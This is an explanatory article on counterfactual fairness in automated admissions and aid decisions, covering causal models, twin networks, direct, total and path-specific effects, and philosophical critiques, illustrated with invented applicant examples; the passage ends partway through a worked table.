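# Counterfactual fairness in automated admissions and aid decisions: comparing the same applicant under two races

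## What the comparison asks and how it is defined

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging automated decisions about people. A decision meets it if the person would have received the same decision as a member of a different demographic group, with everything not caused by group membership unchanged. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) named the criterion and defined it mathematically in *Counterfactual Fairness*, building on computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

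Suppose Dana, who is Black, applies to a doctoral programme in computer science. Software scores her file at 3.8 out of 5. Professors read in full only the files that score above 3.83, so hers gets a quick check and then a rejection. An auditor wants to know whether the software would have given her the same score had she been white. The auditor has to work out what a white Dana's file would contain, and it might differ from hers in more than the box marked "race". She might have grown up in another neighbourhood, gone to another college and had different test scores. This white Dana is her counterfactual twin, the same applicant as she would have been, according to a causal model, if her race were different. The auditor compares the decision about Dana with the decision about her twin.

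### Automated decisions in admissions and aid

The cut-off of 3.83 comes from GRADE, a system that the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin used for its doctoral admissions. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built it by fitting a logistic regression to 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled with the committee's decision. A logistic regression is a formula that adds up weighted features of a file and converts the sum into a probability. The model therefore predicts what the committee would decide rather than who would make a good researcher.

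In 2013 GRADE scored 588 new applicants. It put 27 of them above 4.4 (likely admits), 148 between 4.4 and 3.83 (possible admits) and 413 at or below 3.83 (likely rejects). Reviewers had to give a full reading, usually ten to thirty minutes, only to files in the middle band. For the rest, they checked the score against information the model didn't have, such as publications and awards, which took about a fifth of the time. People made every admissions decision, but the score determined whose file got a full reading, so an auditor would want to test who got one as well as who was admitted.

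The department dropped GRADE in 2020 after graduate students criticized it on Twitter. In a tweet preserved in the AI Incident Database, the department cited the potential for such systems to encode bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the software had become too difficult to maintain.

Few colleges report using artificial intelligence to judge applications, though the best count is already dated. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a College Board survey sent to about 2,800 institutions in July 2025, which more than 300 answered. In the 2024–25 cycle, 5% of them used AI to sort and process applications, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score those materials automatically. Another 19% were considering using it for the analysis and 16% for the scoring. Simpler automation is much more common, with 38%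 of the colleges applying an institutional formula to at least some applicants and 35% automatically admitting some on criteria set by a state or university system. Like a trained model, such a formula is a classifier because it turns an application into a decision or a score, and an auditor can ask of either whether the same applicant would get a different result under another race.

Some large universities have changed how they review applications since that survey cycle. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that Virginia Tech had replaced one of the two human readers of each short essay with a model trained on past essays and the scoring rubric. The university had received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places the year before. A second person reviews an essay only when the model and the human reader differ by more than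 two points on a twelve-point scale, so a smaller shift in the model's score, whatever its cause, can go without that review. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill also uses AI programs to produce data points about essays and transcripts. Nobody could say with confidence how far the practice had spread by the autumn of 2026. In September, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, to find out how, and how widely, colleges use AI in admissions and in choosing scholarship holders.

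Colleges also buy enrollment management software. According to a congressional letter on the website of the Office of Senator Grassley, this software analyses purchased data on hundreds of thousands of test-takers and recommends prices to colleges. In a February 2025 survey reported in *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026), 71.2% of the 125 graduate admissions professionals who answered the question disagreed that AI would make admissions fairer within two to four years.

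### Causal graphs, structural equations and the twin network

Nobody can observe Dana's twin, the same applicant with a different race, so an auditor has to derive the twin from a causal model of what produced Dana's file. Pearl's theory of causality provides the components of that model.

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For Dana, an auditor might draw an arrow from race to the college she attended, another from college to her score on the GRE (a standardised test for graduate applicants), and arrows from both college and GRE score to the software's output. Any variable reachable from race by following the arrows is a descendant of race, so college, GRE score and output are descendants in this graph. If the auditor assumes that race has no influence on Dana's preferred research area, then research area is not a descendant.

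The graph shows only which variables matter to which. A structural equation adds how. In an invented example, let $G$ be an applicant's percentile on the quantitative part of the GRE, and let $C$ equal 1 if the applicant's college teaches a strong mathematics sequence and 0 if it does not:

$$G = 50 + 15\,C + U_G$$

The last term, $U_G$, is a background variable. It stands for everything else that affected this person's score but isn't recorded in any file, such as talent, hours of practice, or a bad night's sleep. Nothing in the model causes the background variables, and once they have values, the equations determine every recorded fact about the applicant. A set of such equations, together with a probability distribution over the background variables, is a structural causal model. Such a model is hard to write down. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes the background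 variable as a collection of pre-existing quantities that "may not be easy to comprehend, let alone specify".

To model an intervention, the auditor replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value. Setting $C = 1$ for every applicant simulates an experiment that sends them all to colleges with strong mathematics teaching. The other equations stay the same, so the change passes along the arrows to the GRE score and then to the software's output. To test counterfactual fairness, the auditor intervenes on race.

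To build a twin network, the auditor draws the graph twice, once with Dana's actual race and once with race set to another value, and connects both copies to the same background variables. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) traces the method to work by Alexander Balke and Pearl in 1994. The shared background variables make the second applicant Dana's twin rather than some other white applicant. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) explains that the facts of the actual world limit the possible values of the background variables, which carry that information into the counterfactual world. If Dana scored well above what is expected for her college, her $U_G$ is high, and her twin has the same $U_G$. Pearl's procedure for working out the twin's file has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues tried on law school data.

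### The definition

Kusner and colleagues write $A$ for the protected attribute (here race), $X$ for the other recorded facts in the file, $U$ for the background variables and $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's output. The classifier is counterfactually fair if, for any file $x$ and race $a$,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

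for every possible output $y$ and every other race $a'$ that the attribute can take.

The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides. It describes the actual applicant, a Black woman with Dana's file, and the auditor uses it to infer what her background variables probably are. The two sides differ only in the subscript. On the left, race keeps its actual value, and on the right, an intervention sets it to another. Given everything the file reveals about the applicant, each possible output must be exactly as probable for the twin as for her. The definition uses probabilities because a file seldom determines the background variables completely, so the auditor usually has a range of possible twins, weighted by probability.

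Kusner and colleagues distinguish the prediction $\hat{Y}$ from the outcome $Y$ that the classifier is trying to predict, and apply the criterion only to $\hat{Y}$. In GRADE's case, $Y$ was the committee's past decisions. If the committee had been biased, a model that reproduced its decisions perfectly would have failed the criterion. A lottery among all applicants would pass, even though it predicts those decisions poorly, because the criterion does not measure accuracy.

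A classifier is certain to pass if it uses only variables that are not descendants of race, because those variables are the same for the applicant and the twin. A classifier that uses descendants of race can pass only if their influences happen to cancel out, which Kusner and colleagues expect not to happen in general. The result also depends on the graph. An auditor who omits an arrow from race to research area will pass a classifier that an auditor who includes it would fail.

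The comparison also assumes that the same trained classifier scores both versions of the applicant. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, retrained a model for ranking applicants on random resamples of the same admissions data and found that at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth. An auditor who scored Dana with one trained version and her twin with another could mistake the difference between the models for an effect of race.

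### Four other measures of fairness

The most familiar alternative is to leave race out of the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. American colleges have had little choice but to do this since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. Leaving race out does not remove its influence through the rest of the applicant's file.

GRADE shows the difficulty. When Waters and Miikkulainen gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, it assigned all three a weight of zero. Their fitting method penalises every weight and keeps only 58 of 427 features, so the zero for ethnicity means that it added too little to the prediction once the other features were included. It does not establish their conclusion that the department's decisions rested on academic merit. One of the most heavily weighted features was the applicant's last institution,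 which the system rated by how often the committee had previously admitted people from there. For a college that had sent no applicants, the system used the admission rate of institutions with two applicants or fewer. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that such a system might undervalue historically Black universities. If race influences where people study, it could have affected the score through this rating. It is unknown whether this changed anyone's result, because there seems to have been no audit of how scores differed between groups.

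Omitting race from a model can even create a disparity where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from colour alone will overcharge them. If it uses both colour and race, it can separate the preference linked to race from the one linked to aggression, and in a linear model its prediction then depends only on aggression. In admissions, the effect of removing race has to be measured. When Lee and colleagues removed it from a ranking model for a selective American institution, the top-ranked pool became less diverse, with no meaningful gain in academic merit.

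Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. It requires a measure of distance, $d(i,j)$, between any two applicants $i$ and $j$, which is hard to find in admissions. If the distance takes GRE scores at face value, Dana is similar to a white applicant with the same score, and the measure misses any effect race had on her score. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that counterfactual and individual fairness would be indistinguishable if the twin differed from the applicant only in the protected attribute. They differ when race also influences other entries in the file.

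Demographic parity requires the classifier's outputs to have the same distribution in each group, $P(\hat{Y} \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A=1)$, which for a yes-or-no decision means equal admission rates. A college could meet this requirement by admitting 15% of white applicants on their records and 15% of Black applicants by lottery. A strong Black applicant could then be rejected even though she would have been admitted if she were white.

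Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would succeed ($Y=1$), each group have the same chance of selection: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$. The measure therefore depends on how $Y$ is defined. For a system like GRADE, "success" means that the committee said yes, so the measure would leave out any good Black applicants the committee had wrongly turned away.

### Why the criterion concerns individuals

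In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) classify demographic parity and equal opportunity as group-level criteria based on statistical association, and counterfactual fairness as an individual-level criterion based on causes. Whether a measure concerns groups or individuals is separate from whether it is causal. The average effect of race, for example, is causal but concerns only a group. It is the change in the admission rate if an intervention switched the race of every applicant in a pool.

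The average effect of race on admissions decisions can be zero even when race changes individual decisions. Suppose that 200 Black applicants apply to a college whose classifier penalises weak schools and rewards time spent in a mentoring scheme. Suppose also that being Black makes an applicant more likely to have attended a weak school and more likely to have joined the scheme. Switching race might turn 30 rejections into admissions and 30 admissions into rejections. The average effect would be zero, but the classifier would fail the criterion for each of those 60 applicants.

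Comparing Dana with an actual white applicant who has the same GRE percentile does not solve this, because the two can have the same score for different reasons. Suppose both are at the 70th percentile, but Dana's college had no strong mathematics sequence and the other applicant's did. Under the equation above, Dana's $U_G$ is 20 and the other applicant's is 5, so the white applicant is not the person Dana would have been had she been white. Kusner and colleagues specifically warn against this substitution.

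*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* separates the general question of what a cause does from the question of whether it made the difference in a case that has already happened. Settling what would have happened in a particular case requires the further assumption that the background variable has the same value in both worlds. Even with that assumption, the observed frequencies may fit several answers. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, showed that different sets of equations can produce the same probabilities for everything observable and still imply different counterfactuals.

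Suppose a college admits exactly those applicants who took calculus, and half of the applicants of each race did. Race may have had no effect on who took calculus, so that each applicant would have made the same choice as a member of the other race. Or the disposition that leads a person to take calculus as a white student may lead that same person to avoid it as a Black student, and vice versa. The records are identical in both cases, and the average effect of race is zero, but in the first case every applicant would get the same decision under the other race, and in the second case none would. An auditor can decide which case applies only by assuming something about how students come to take calculus.

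## Deciding what changes when race changes

Before an auditor can construct Dana's twin, someone has to decide how much of her file should change along with her race. One option is to change only the race that the decision-maker sees on the application. The resulting change in the decision is the direct effect of race. Another option is to change race together with everything it affects, including schools and test scores, which gives the total effect. A college can also choose certain causal paths from race to the decision and let the change pass only along those, which gives a path-specific effect. Kusner and colleagues built their main definition on the total effect.

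A classifier can pass one of these comparisons and fail another for the same applicant. Data alone cannot show which comparison is right, because that depends on which influences of race the college should be responsible for.

### One applicant under three comparisons

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, draw a small graph of college admissions in which the three effects come apart. Race affects the educational opportunities a student has before college. Opportunities affect how well prepared the student is, and they also affect the score on an admissions test such as the SAT. Preparation affects the score too. The committee sees only race and the test score. Race can therefore reach the decision by three routes:

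- race → decision
- race → opportunity → test score → decision
- race → opportunity → preparation → test score → decision

Some invented equations show how the comparisons differ. Let $A$ be 0 for a Black applicant and 1 for a white one, $E$ an index of opportunity, $M$ a measure of preparation and $T$ the test score:

$$E = 4 + 2A + U_E$$
$$M = 30 + 5E + U_M$$
$$T = 600 + 20E + 6M + U_T$$

Marcus is a Black applicant whose background variables are $U_E = 1$, $U_M = 5$ and $U_T = 0$. His opportunity index is 5, his preparation is 60 and his score is 1,060. The college's software ignores race and admits everyone at or above a cut-off score.

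| File | Race shown | Preparation | Test score | Cut-off 1,080 | Cut-off 1,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's own | Black | 60 | 1,060 | reject | reject |
| Direct effect | white | 60 | 1,060 | reject | reject |
| Path-specific effect (test access only) | Black | 60 | 1,100 | admit | reject |
| Total effect | white | 70 | 1,160 | admit | admit |

To measure the direct effect, the auditor changes only the race on the file, so the score stays at 1,060. To measure the total effect, the auditor sets $A$ to 1 and solves all three equations with the same background variables, which raises opportunity to 7, preparation to 70 and the score to 1,160.

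The path-specific row is for a committee that accepts one influence of race and rejects another. Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine a committee that considers the route through preparation legitimate, since preparation is what it wants to select for. The same committee objects to the route that runs from opportunity straight to the test score, because that route may reflect access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. To isolate it, the auditor calculates

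$$\bar{E} = f_E(a'), \qquad M = f_M(E), \qquad \bar{T} = f_T(\bar{E}, M), \qquad \bar{D} = f_D(a, \bar{T})$$

where $a$ is Marcus's actual race, $a'$ is the other race, each $f$ is the equation for the variable in its subscript, and a bar marks a value that the change has reached. The auditor first works out the opportunity Marcus would have had as a white student, which is 7. Preparation keeps its actual value of 60, because it depends on the actual opportunity of 5. The test equation then combines the new opportunity with the old preparation and gives $600 + 140 + 360 = 1{,}100$. Finally, the software receives this score together with Marcus's actual race.

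So 40 points of the 100-point gap between Marcus and his white twin come through test access, and the other 60 come through preparation. With a cut-off of 1,080, those 40 points change the decision, so the software fails the committee's comparison. With a cut-off of 1,120, it passes that comparison but still fails the total-effect comparison.

The path-specific file combines a white student's access to the test with the preparation of a student who had Marcus's schooling, so it describes no applicant from either world. It also leaves any direct use of race in place, because the software still treats Marcus's file as a Black applicant's. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention that a college might want this so that it could consider race openly as part of an affirmative action policy while guarding against bias in the test. To divide the 100 points, an auditor who has race and test scores also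 needs some record of preparation or an assumption about it.

The general condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\Pi,A,a'} \mid W] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid W]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of routes that carry the change, $D_{\Pi,A,a'}$ is the decision after the change has passed along them, and $W$ is the information by which the auditor groups applicants. If $W$ is the whole file, the auditor compares admission rates among applicants with identical files. If $W$ is only race, the auditor compares rates for a whole racial group, where gains and losses can cancel out. When $\Pi$ contains every route and $W$ is the whole file, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that imposing such conditions usually reduces both the number of graduates and diversity, but an auditor can measure the effects of the change in race without imposing the conditions.

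### Choosing the routes

The best-known case for excusing a route concerns applicants' sex. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female graduate applicants than male ones, and women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the easier department, and the rest apply to the other, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined figures disappears or reverses within each subgroup.

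On the total-effect definition, this university fails. A woman who applied to the harder department might have chosen the easier one as a man, and so had a better chance of admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) contains a proof that, in a version of the example without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so the university would have to admit men and women at equal overall rates. The implication holds in this case, which is the one people most often cite, but Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it does not hold for every causal graph.

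Kusner and colleagues address the Berkeley case in a supplement, using a path-dependent version of their criterion. The auditor changes the applicant's sex but keeps the actual choice of department, and so detects only the effect of sex that does not pass through that choice. They justify this by arguing that applicants control which department they choose, whatever cultural background lies behind the choice.

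Holding an applicant's choices fixed is harder to justify in some admissions cases than in others. Suppose that Black applicants to a university apply less often to its engineering school, which has places to spare. Some may prefer other subjects, while others may have attended high schools that taught no calculus. The application records look the same in both cases, but a committee that holds the choice of school fixed treats the missing calculus course as the applicant's own decision. The committee could instead record which high schools offer calculus and add that variable to the causal graph. Changing the applicant's race could then change whether their high school offered calculus without changing their preferences.

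The auditor also has to decide whether changing Dana's race changes her mother's. Suppose that her mother's race affected what she earned, and her earnings paid for Dana's schooling. If the auditor changes only Dana's race, the family's savings stay the same, because a daughter's race does not cause her mother's income. The family may have been richer if the auditor also treats the mother's race as a protected attribute and changes it too. Kusner and colleagues recommended including such attributes, and gave mother's race as their example. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, later wrote that the definition of counterfactual fairness had never required this. He says that people have to make a value judgement about which attributes to protect before any calculation starts.

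### The same test score or the same person

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, treat the direct and total effects as two different legal ideals. Their equal opportunity criterion compares the decision for an applicant of race $a$ and test score $t$, $D(a,t)$, with the decision for race $a'$ and the same score, $D(a',t)$. This is a direct-effect criterion, unlike the group measure of the same name. Their affirmative action criterion compares $D(a,T(a))$ with $D(a',T(a'))$, so the score changes along with race. They note that this second criterion is identical to counterfactual fairness.

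Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated records of 5,000 applicants to a university whose committee favours men. Being male also adds two points on a hundred-point test. A standard classifier trained on these decisions gives a woman with a score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. After they adjust the classifier to meet their equal-opportunity criterion, both have a 77% chance. After they adjust it for counterfactual fairness, the woman has a 78% chance and the man 76%. She reached 85 without the two points he got for being male, so under the causal model her score is evidence of slightly more ability or effort than his.

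The direct-effect criterion therefore requires the university to treat two applicants equally, while the total-effect criterion requires it to treat them differently. No classifier can satisfy both if its chance of admission rises steadily with a score that the protected attribute affects. Wang and colleagues state more broadly that no decision can satisfy both, but a lottery does. The gap of two percentage points between the applicants is small only because the simulated advantage on the test is small. In the invented equations above, the corresponding advantage was 100 points.

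The term "counterfactual fairness" can mislead an auditor. Google's *Fairness*, a module in the company's online machine-learning course, uses it for a direct comparison of two candidates. In the module's example, a college has 100 candidates and knows the demographic group of only six. The recommended test is to find two candidates from different groups who are equally qualified in every respect and check whether the model makes the same prediction for both. According to the module, this test is practical for colleges that lack the data for group measures, but a few matched pairs may not reveal bias against a whole group.

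This test differs from the one Kusner and colleagues defined. It compares two real people and holds fixed every entry in the file that race might have affected. A classifier that does not receive race as an input and has no random element will pass for every matched pair, because it gives identical files identical outputs, however much race has influenced their contents. If a supplier reports that its admissions software is counterfactually fair, a college needs to find out whether the supplier let the applicant's test scores change with race.

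### Whether the applicant can stay the same

The examples so far have assumed that Marcus could have been white and still have been Marcus. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects this way of thinking about discrimination. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Experiments that send out the same application under different names follow the same logic. In her view, these experiments reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name.

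Kohler-Hausmann starts from a constructivist theory of race, which holds that racial categories have no basis in biology. Slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregated housing and schooling created the categories, and present institutions maintain them. On this theory, being Black in the United States means occupying a position within those arrangements. An auditor who changes the name on a file doesn't change that position, and changing it would also change much of what makes the two applicants comparable. This objection would apply even if an experimenter could perfectly disguise a person as a member of another race, and she stresses that it differs from the familiar objection that nobody can manipulate a person's race in an experiment.

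Her argument challenges the direct effect most. A name experiment still shows that readers responded to the name, but on her account this response is not the effect of race, and it does not by itself explain what was wrong with the decision. The philosopher Lily Hu develops the second point in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019). If discrimination were simply an irrational response to a surface trait, an experiment comparing applicants named Katie and Claire would be as important as one comparing Greg and Jamal. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of the social history attached to those names.

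In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu considers whether this criticism also applies to total and path-specific effects, which change much more than a name. Her example is an employer evaluating Jamal, a Black high-school junior with a 3.7 grade point average at a school Hu describes as predominantly Black. To find out whether the employer treated him fairly, an auditor needs his white counterpart, Greg. Greg could have the same 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 at the same school if adjusted for the average gap between Black and white students there, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby if adjusted for the national gap. Hu asks which version of Greg determines whether Jamal was treated fairly.

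The choice of counterpart can decide the result of an audit. If a scholarship requires an average of 3.85, only the Greg with 3.9 receives it, so the rule fails the audit when he is the counterpart and passes with either of the others.

Some of this ambiguity disappears once the auditor chooses a comparison. The Greg with a 3.7 is the comparison for the direct effect. The Greg with a 3.9 still attends Jamal's school, so the change of race has not affected the choice of school, whereas the Greg with a 3.82 attends a different one. It is harder to decide how large the adjustment should be. A causal modeller would say that neither the school's gap nor the national one is right, because an average difference between Black and white students can reflect more than the effect of race. The modeller needs to estimate the effect of race on students like Jamal, which requires deciding who those students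 are. Using students at his school, in his state or in the whole country may give different answers. Hu's example is therefore a problem for total and path-specific effects, but not for the direct effect.

Hu also doubts that the causal calculation adds anything. She argues that people first judge an outcome unfair and then draw their causal graphs to match. Her example is Stuyvesant, a selective public high school in New York that had admitted a single-digit number of Black students. In her view, we can decide whether this was unfair from our judgements about the purpose of elite public schools and the value of racial balance in them, without a causal model. She may be right about a result this extreme, but her argument is less convincing for an audit of a classifier whose results nobody has seen yet. A committee can commit in advance to accepting the route through preparation and rejecting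 the one through test access, and the calculation can then show that its software fails that standard. In Marcus's case, the outcome depended on whether the cut-off was 1,080 or 1,120, and the committee could not have worked that out from its moral views alone.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise a related problem about similarity. One established way to evaluate the claim that a college would have admitted Nora had she not been Latina is to look at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. The answer may depend on whether we count a world as similar because she attends the same school or because her family has the same rank in its own community. Since people can order the worlds in many ways, they can reach contradictory verdicts about the same rejection.

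Kasirzadeh and Smart criticize Kusner and colleagues in particular, whom they describe as assuming that everything else about the person stays the same. That assumption fits a direct comparison, but the definition Kusner and colleagues use allows every descendant of race to change. Kasirzadeh and Smart's point about similarity does apply to the total effect, because the auditor's graph and equations determine which alternative world is used for the comparison. They advise anyone who uses these counterfactuals to state the choices and value judgements behind them.

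### Perceived race and separable components

The statistician Paul Holland raised an older objection in 1986. He wrote that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. His slogan was "no causation without manipulation". The objection applies most strongly to the total effect, which involves changing an applicant's race early enough to affect their schooling.

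Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, respond by studying the perception of race. An experimenter can change what a reader believes about an applicant's race, for example by changing a name. The cause then begins to operate when the reader forms that belief. This timing matters because holding fixed something the cause has already altered produces an error called post-treatment bias. If the cause is Marcus's race from birth, his test score comes after it, and holding the score fixed removes part of the effect. If the cause is a reader's perception of his race, the score was already in the file, so the analyst can hold it fixed without that bias.

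Cases in which a reader mistakes an applicant's race support this approach. Suppose a reader wrongly takes a white applicant for a Black one and marks him down. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, argue that this case needs the same explanation as one in which the reader perceives race accurately, so the victim's actual race cannot be the best explanation of either. However, the perception approach covers only the direct effect, so it does not help an auditor explain how Marcus came to score 1,060.

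It does not satisfy the constructivists either. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that people do not perceive race separately from everything else about a person. They cite experiments in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records, and one in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

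They explain the difficulty with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows its members two versions of a woman moving her mouth and waving a small stick, one with warts and a pointed hat and one without. Her movements are identical, but the observers see a witch casting a spell in the first version and a woman talking to herself and waving a branch in the second. It is unclear whether the anthropologist has changed only the woman's perceived status or also what the observers take her to be doing.

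An admissions reader might take an essay about confronting a teacher as a sign of leadership if the applicant's name suggests one race, and of aggression if it suggests another. An auditor who swaps the name and compares the reader's scores includes this difference in interpretation in the result. Adjusting for the social class that the name suggests then removes part of the name's effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they say what they think a perception of race includes and what they consider fair treatment. Their argument doesn't dispute the measured effect of the name, but it undermines the claim that the measurement is a value-free test for discrimination. With software, the auditor can at least be sure that the two inputs have identical text except for the signal of race, whatever the software then does with them.

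Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, respond to the dispute by proposing that researchers treat race as a composite rather than a single unchangeable trait, and study its elements separately. For an admissions audit, the elements might include an applicant's name, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour. Researchers can vary some of these in an experiment even though they cannot vary race as a whole. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) similarly distinguishes between a protected attribute, on which intervention is often impossible, and its proxies, on which it is sometimes possible.

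Changing the signs of race separately suits path-specific comparisons, because an auditor can change the neighbourhood and keep the name fixed. It also partly answers the constructivist objection, since it does not equate race with any one of its signs. But the separate results need not add up to an effect of race. An applicant's score might stay the same when only the name or only the neighbourhood changes, yet fall when both change. A constructivist can also reply that a neighbourhood matters for race only because of its place in the wider system, which the auditor has not changed.

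### Defending race as a cause

Kusner and colleagues defend the total effect. They treat a variable like race as a simplified record of complex events, and an intervention on it as shorthand for many narrower interventions. For Marcus, these might include a different school assignment, a different response from a bank to his parents and different expectations from his teachers. Each might be feasible alone even if all of them together were not. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because the plausible chains of events leading from race to an outcome are the grounds for calling it unfair.

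Silva is blunter, and in a footnote dismisses as a "zombie" argument the claim that race is too complex to have effects because nobody can define one intervention that controls all its aspects. He refers readers to other work instead of rebutting the claim there. He also quotes an acerbic remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race is a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects anyone's SAT score. The remark is about motives and proves nothing about causation, but it shows why the question matters for admissions. If race cannot be a cause, nobody can say that Marcus's race lowered his score, only that Black applicants have lower scores on average.

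These replies work well against Holland but less well against Kohler-Hausmann, whose objection did not depend on whether an intervention is feasible. The remaining difficulty concerns the background variables that Marcus and his twin share. In the equations above, $U_M = 5$ stands for whatever made Marcus better prepared than his opportunities would predict, and the calculation assumes that $U_M$ would also be 5 if he were white. That assumption is false if $U_M$ consists partly of hours of study and race influenced how much he studied. The auditor can add study hours to the graph as another descendant of race, but something must remain that race did not affect, or the twin has nothing in common with Marcus. A strict constructivist may doubt that anything relevant remains. This doubt threatens the total effect most, and also any path-specific effect that relies on the same variables. The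 direct effect does not depend on them, because the auditor can estimate it without reconstructing Marcus's file.

### Keeping race fixed and changing the starting conditions

Joshua Loftus, who co-wrote the original definition, has since helped develop an approach that leaves the applicant's race unchanged. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals. The auditor keeps every equation as it is, supposes a different outcome, and reasons back to the starting conditions that could have produced it, whereas an ordinary counterfactual replaces the equation for race and follows the consequences forward. For a rejected Black applicant, the auditor works out what would have had to be different for this applicant, still Black, to be admitted.

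Bynum and colleagues use the example of an employer that makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has a qualification score above zero. Half the candidates belong to each group, and scores follow the same bell curve around zero in both. A third of the people who get offers therefore have scores below zero, and all of them belong to the majority. Bynum and colleagues define a person's opportunity as the range of changeable characteristics with which that person could obtain an outcome. One of their criteria requires this range to match the range for the whole population. The employer fails it because a minority candidate can get an offer only with a score above zero, while a majority candidate can get one with any score.

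They also measure effort, the distance between a person's actual characteristics and those that would have produced the other outcome. In the admissions equations, a Black applicant whose background variables are all zero scores 980, and a white applicant with the same background values scores 1,080. With a cut-off of 1,080, the white applicant gets in, while the Black applicant would have needed nearly 17 more points of preparation, each worth six test points. The auditor has found a disparity without supposing that either applicant belonged to another race.

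Bynum and colleagues' method avoids assuming modularity, the idea that one can alter the mechanism behind one variable and leave the others intact. Constructivists doubt that this is possible for race, because they think race and the institutions around it define each other. But Bynum and colleagues still need a causal model that includes race, and they have to decide which characteristics a person could have changed and how to weigh the alternative starting conditions. These decisions involve value judgements, as Hu found the choice of Greg did. They acknowledge one such judgement in a footnote, noting that a measure of qualifications may partly reflect access to resources. The method can show that Black applicants had to do more to get in, but not whether the college would have admitted Marcus if he were white.

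## Constructing the applicant's counterfactual twin

An auditor constructs the file of an applicant's twin with Pearl's three-step procedure: abduction, action and prediction. In abduction, the auditor infers the applicant's background variables from the actual file. In action, the auditor sets race to the other value and leaves the remaining equations unchanged. In prediction, the auditor solves those equations with the new race and the inferred background variables, then runs the classifier on the resulting file.

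### An applicant who misses the cut-off

Suppose a university's software multiplies an applicant's grade average by 400, adds the test score, and admits everyone whose total reaches 2,670. The auditor has settled on the following invented causal model, in which $A$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one (the reverse of the coding in Marcus's equations):

$$G = 3.4 - 0.2A + U_G$$
$$T = 1200 - 100A + U_T$$

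Here $G$ is the grade average, $T$ is the test score, and $U_G$ and $U_T$ stand for everything else that affected them.

Alicia is Black and has a grade average of 3.5 and a test score of 1,180. Her total is $1{,}180 + 400 \times 3.5 = 2{,}580$, so the software rejects her.

For a Black applicant whose background variables are both zero, the equations give a grade average of 3.2 and a test score of 1,100. Alicia's results are 0.3 grade points and 80 test points higher, so $U_G = 0.3$ and $U_T = 80$. The auditor sets $A$ to 0 and solves the equations again. Alicia's twin has a grade average of $3.4 + 0.3 = 3.7$ and a test score of $1{,}200 + 80 = 1{,}280$. The twin's total is 2,760, and the software admits her. The software therefore fails counterfactual fairness in Alicia's case.

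An auditor who compared Alicia with the average white applicant would have missed this, because the software rejects them both. The average white applicant has a 3.4 and a 1,200, for a total of 2,560, which is lower than Alicia's.

The auditor can also let the change of race affect only one part of the file:

| What changes | Grade average | Test score | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Alicia's own file) | 3.5 | 1,180 | 2,580 | reject |
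| Grades only | 3.7 | 1,180 | 2,660 | reject |
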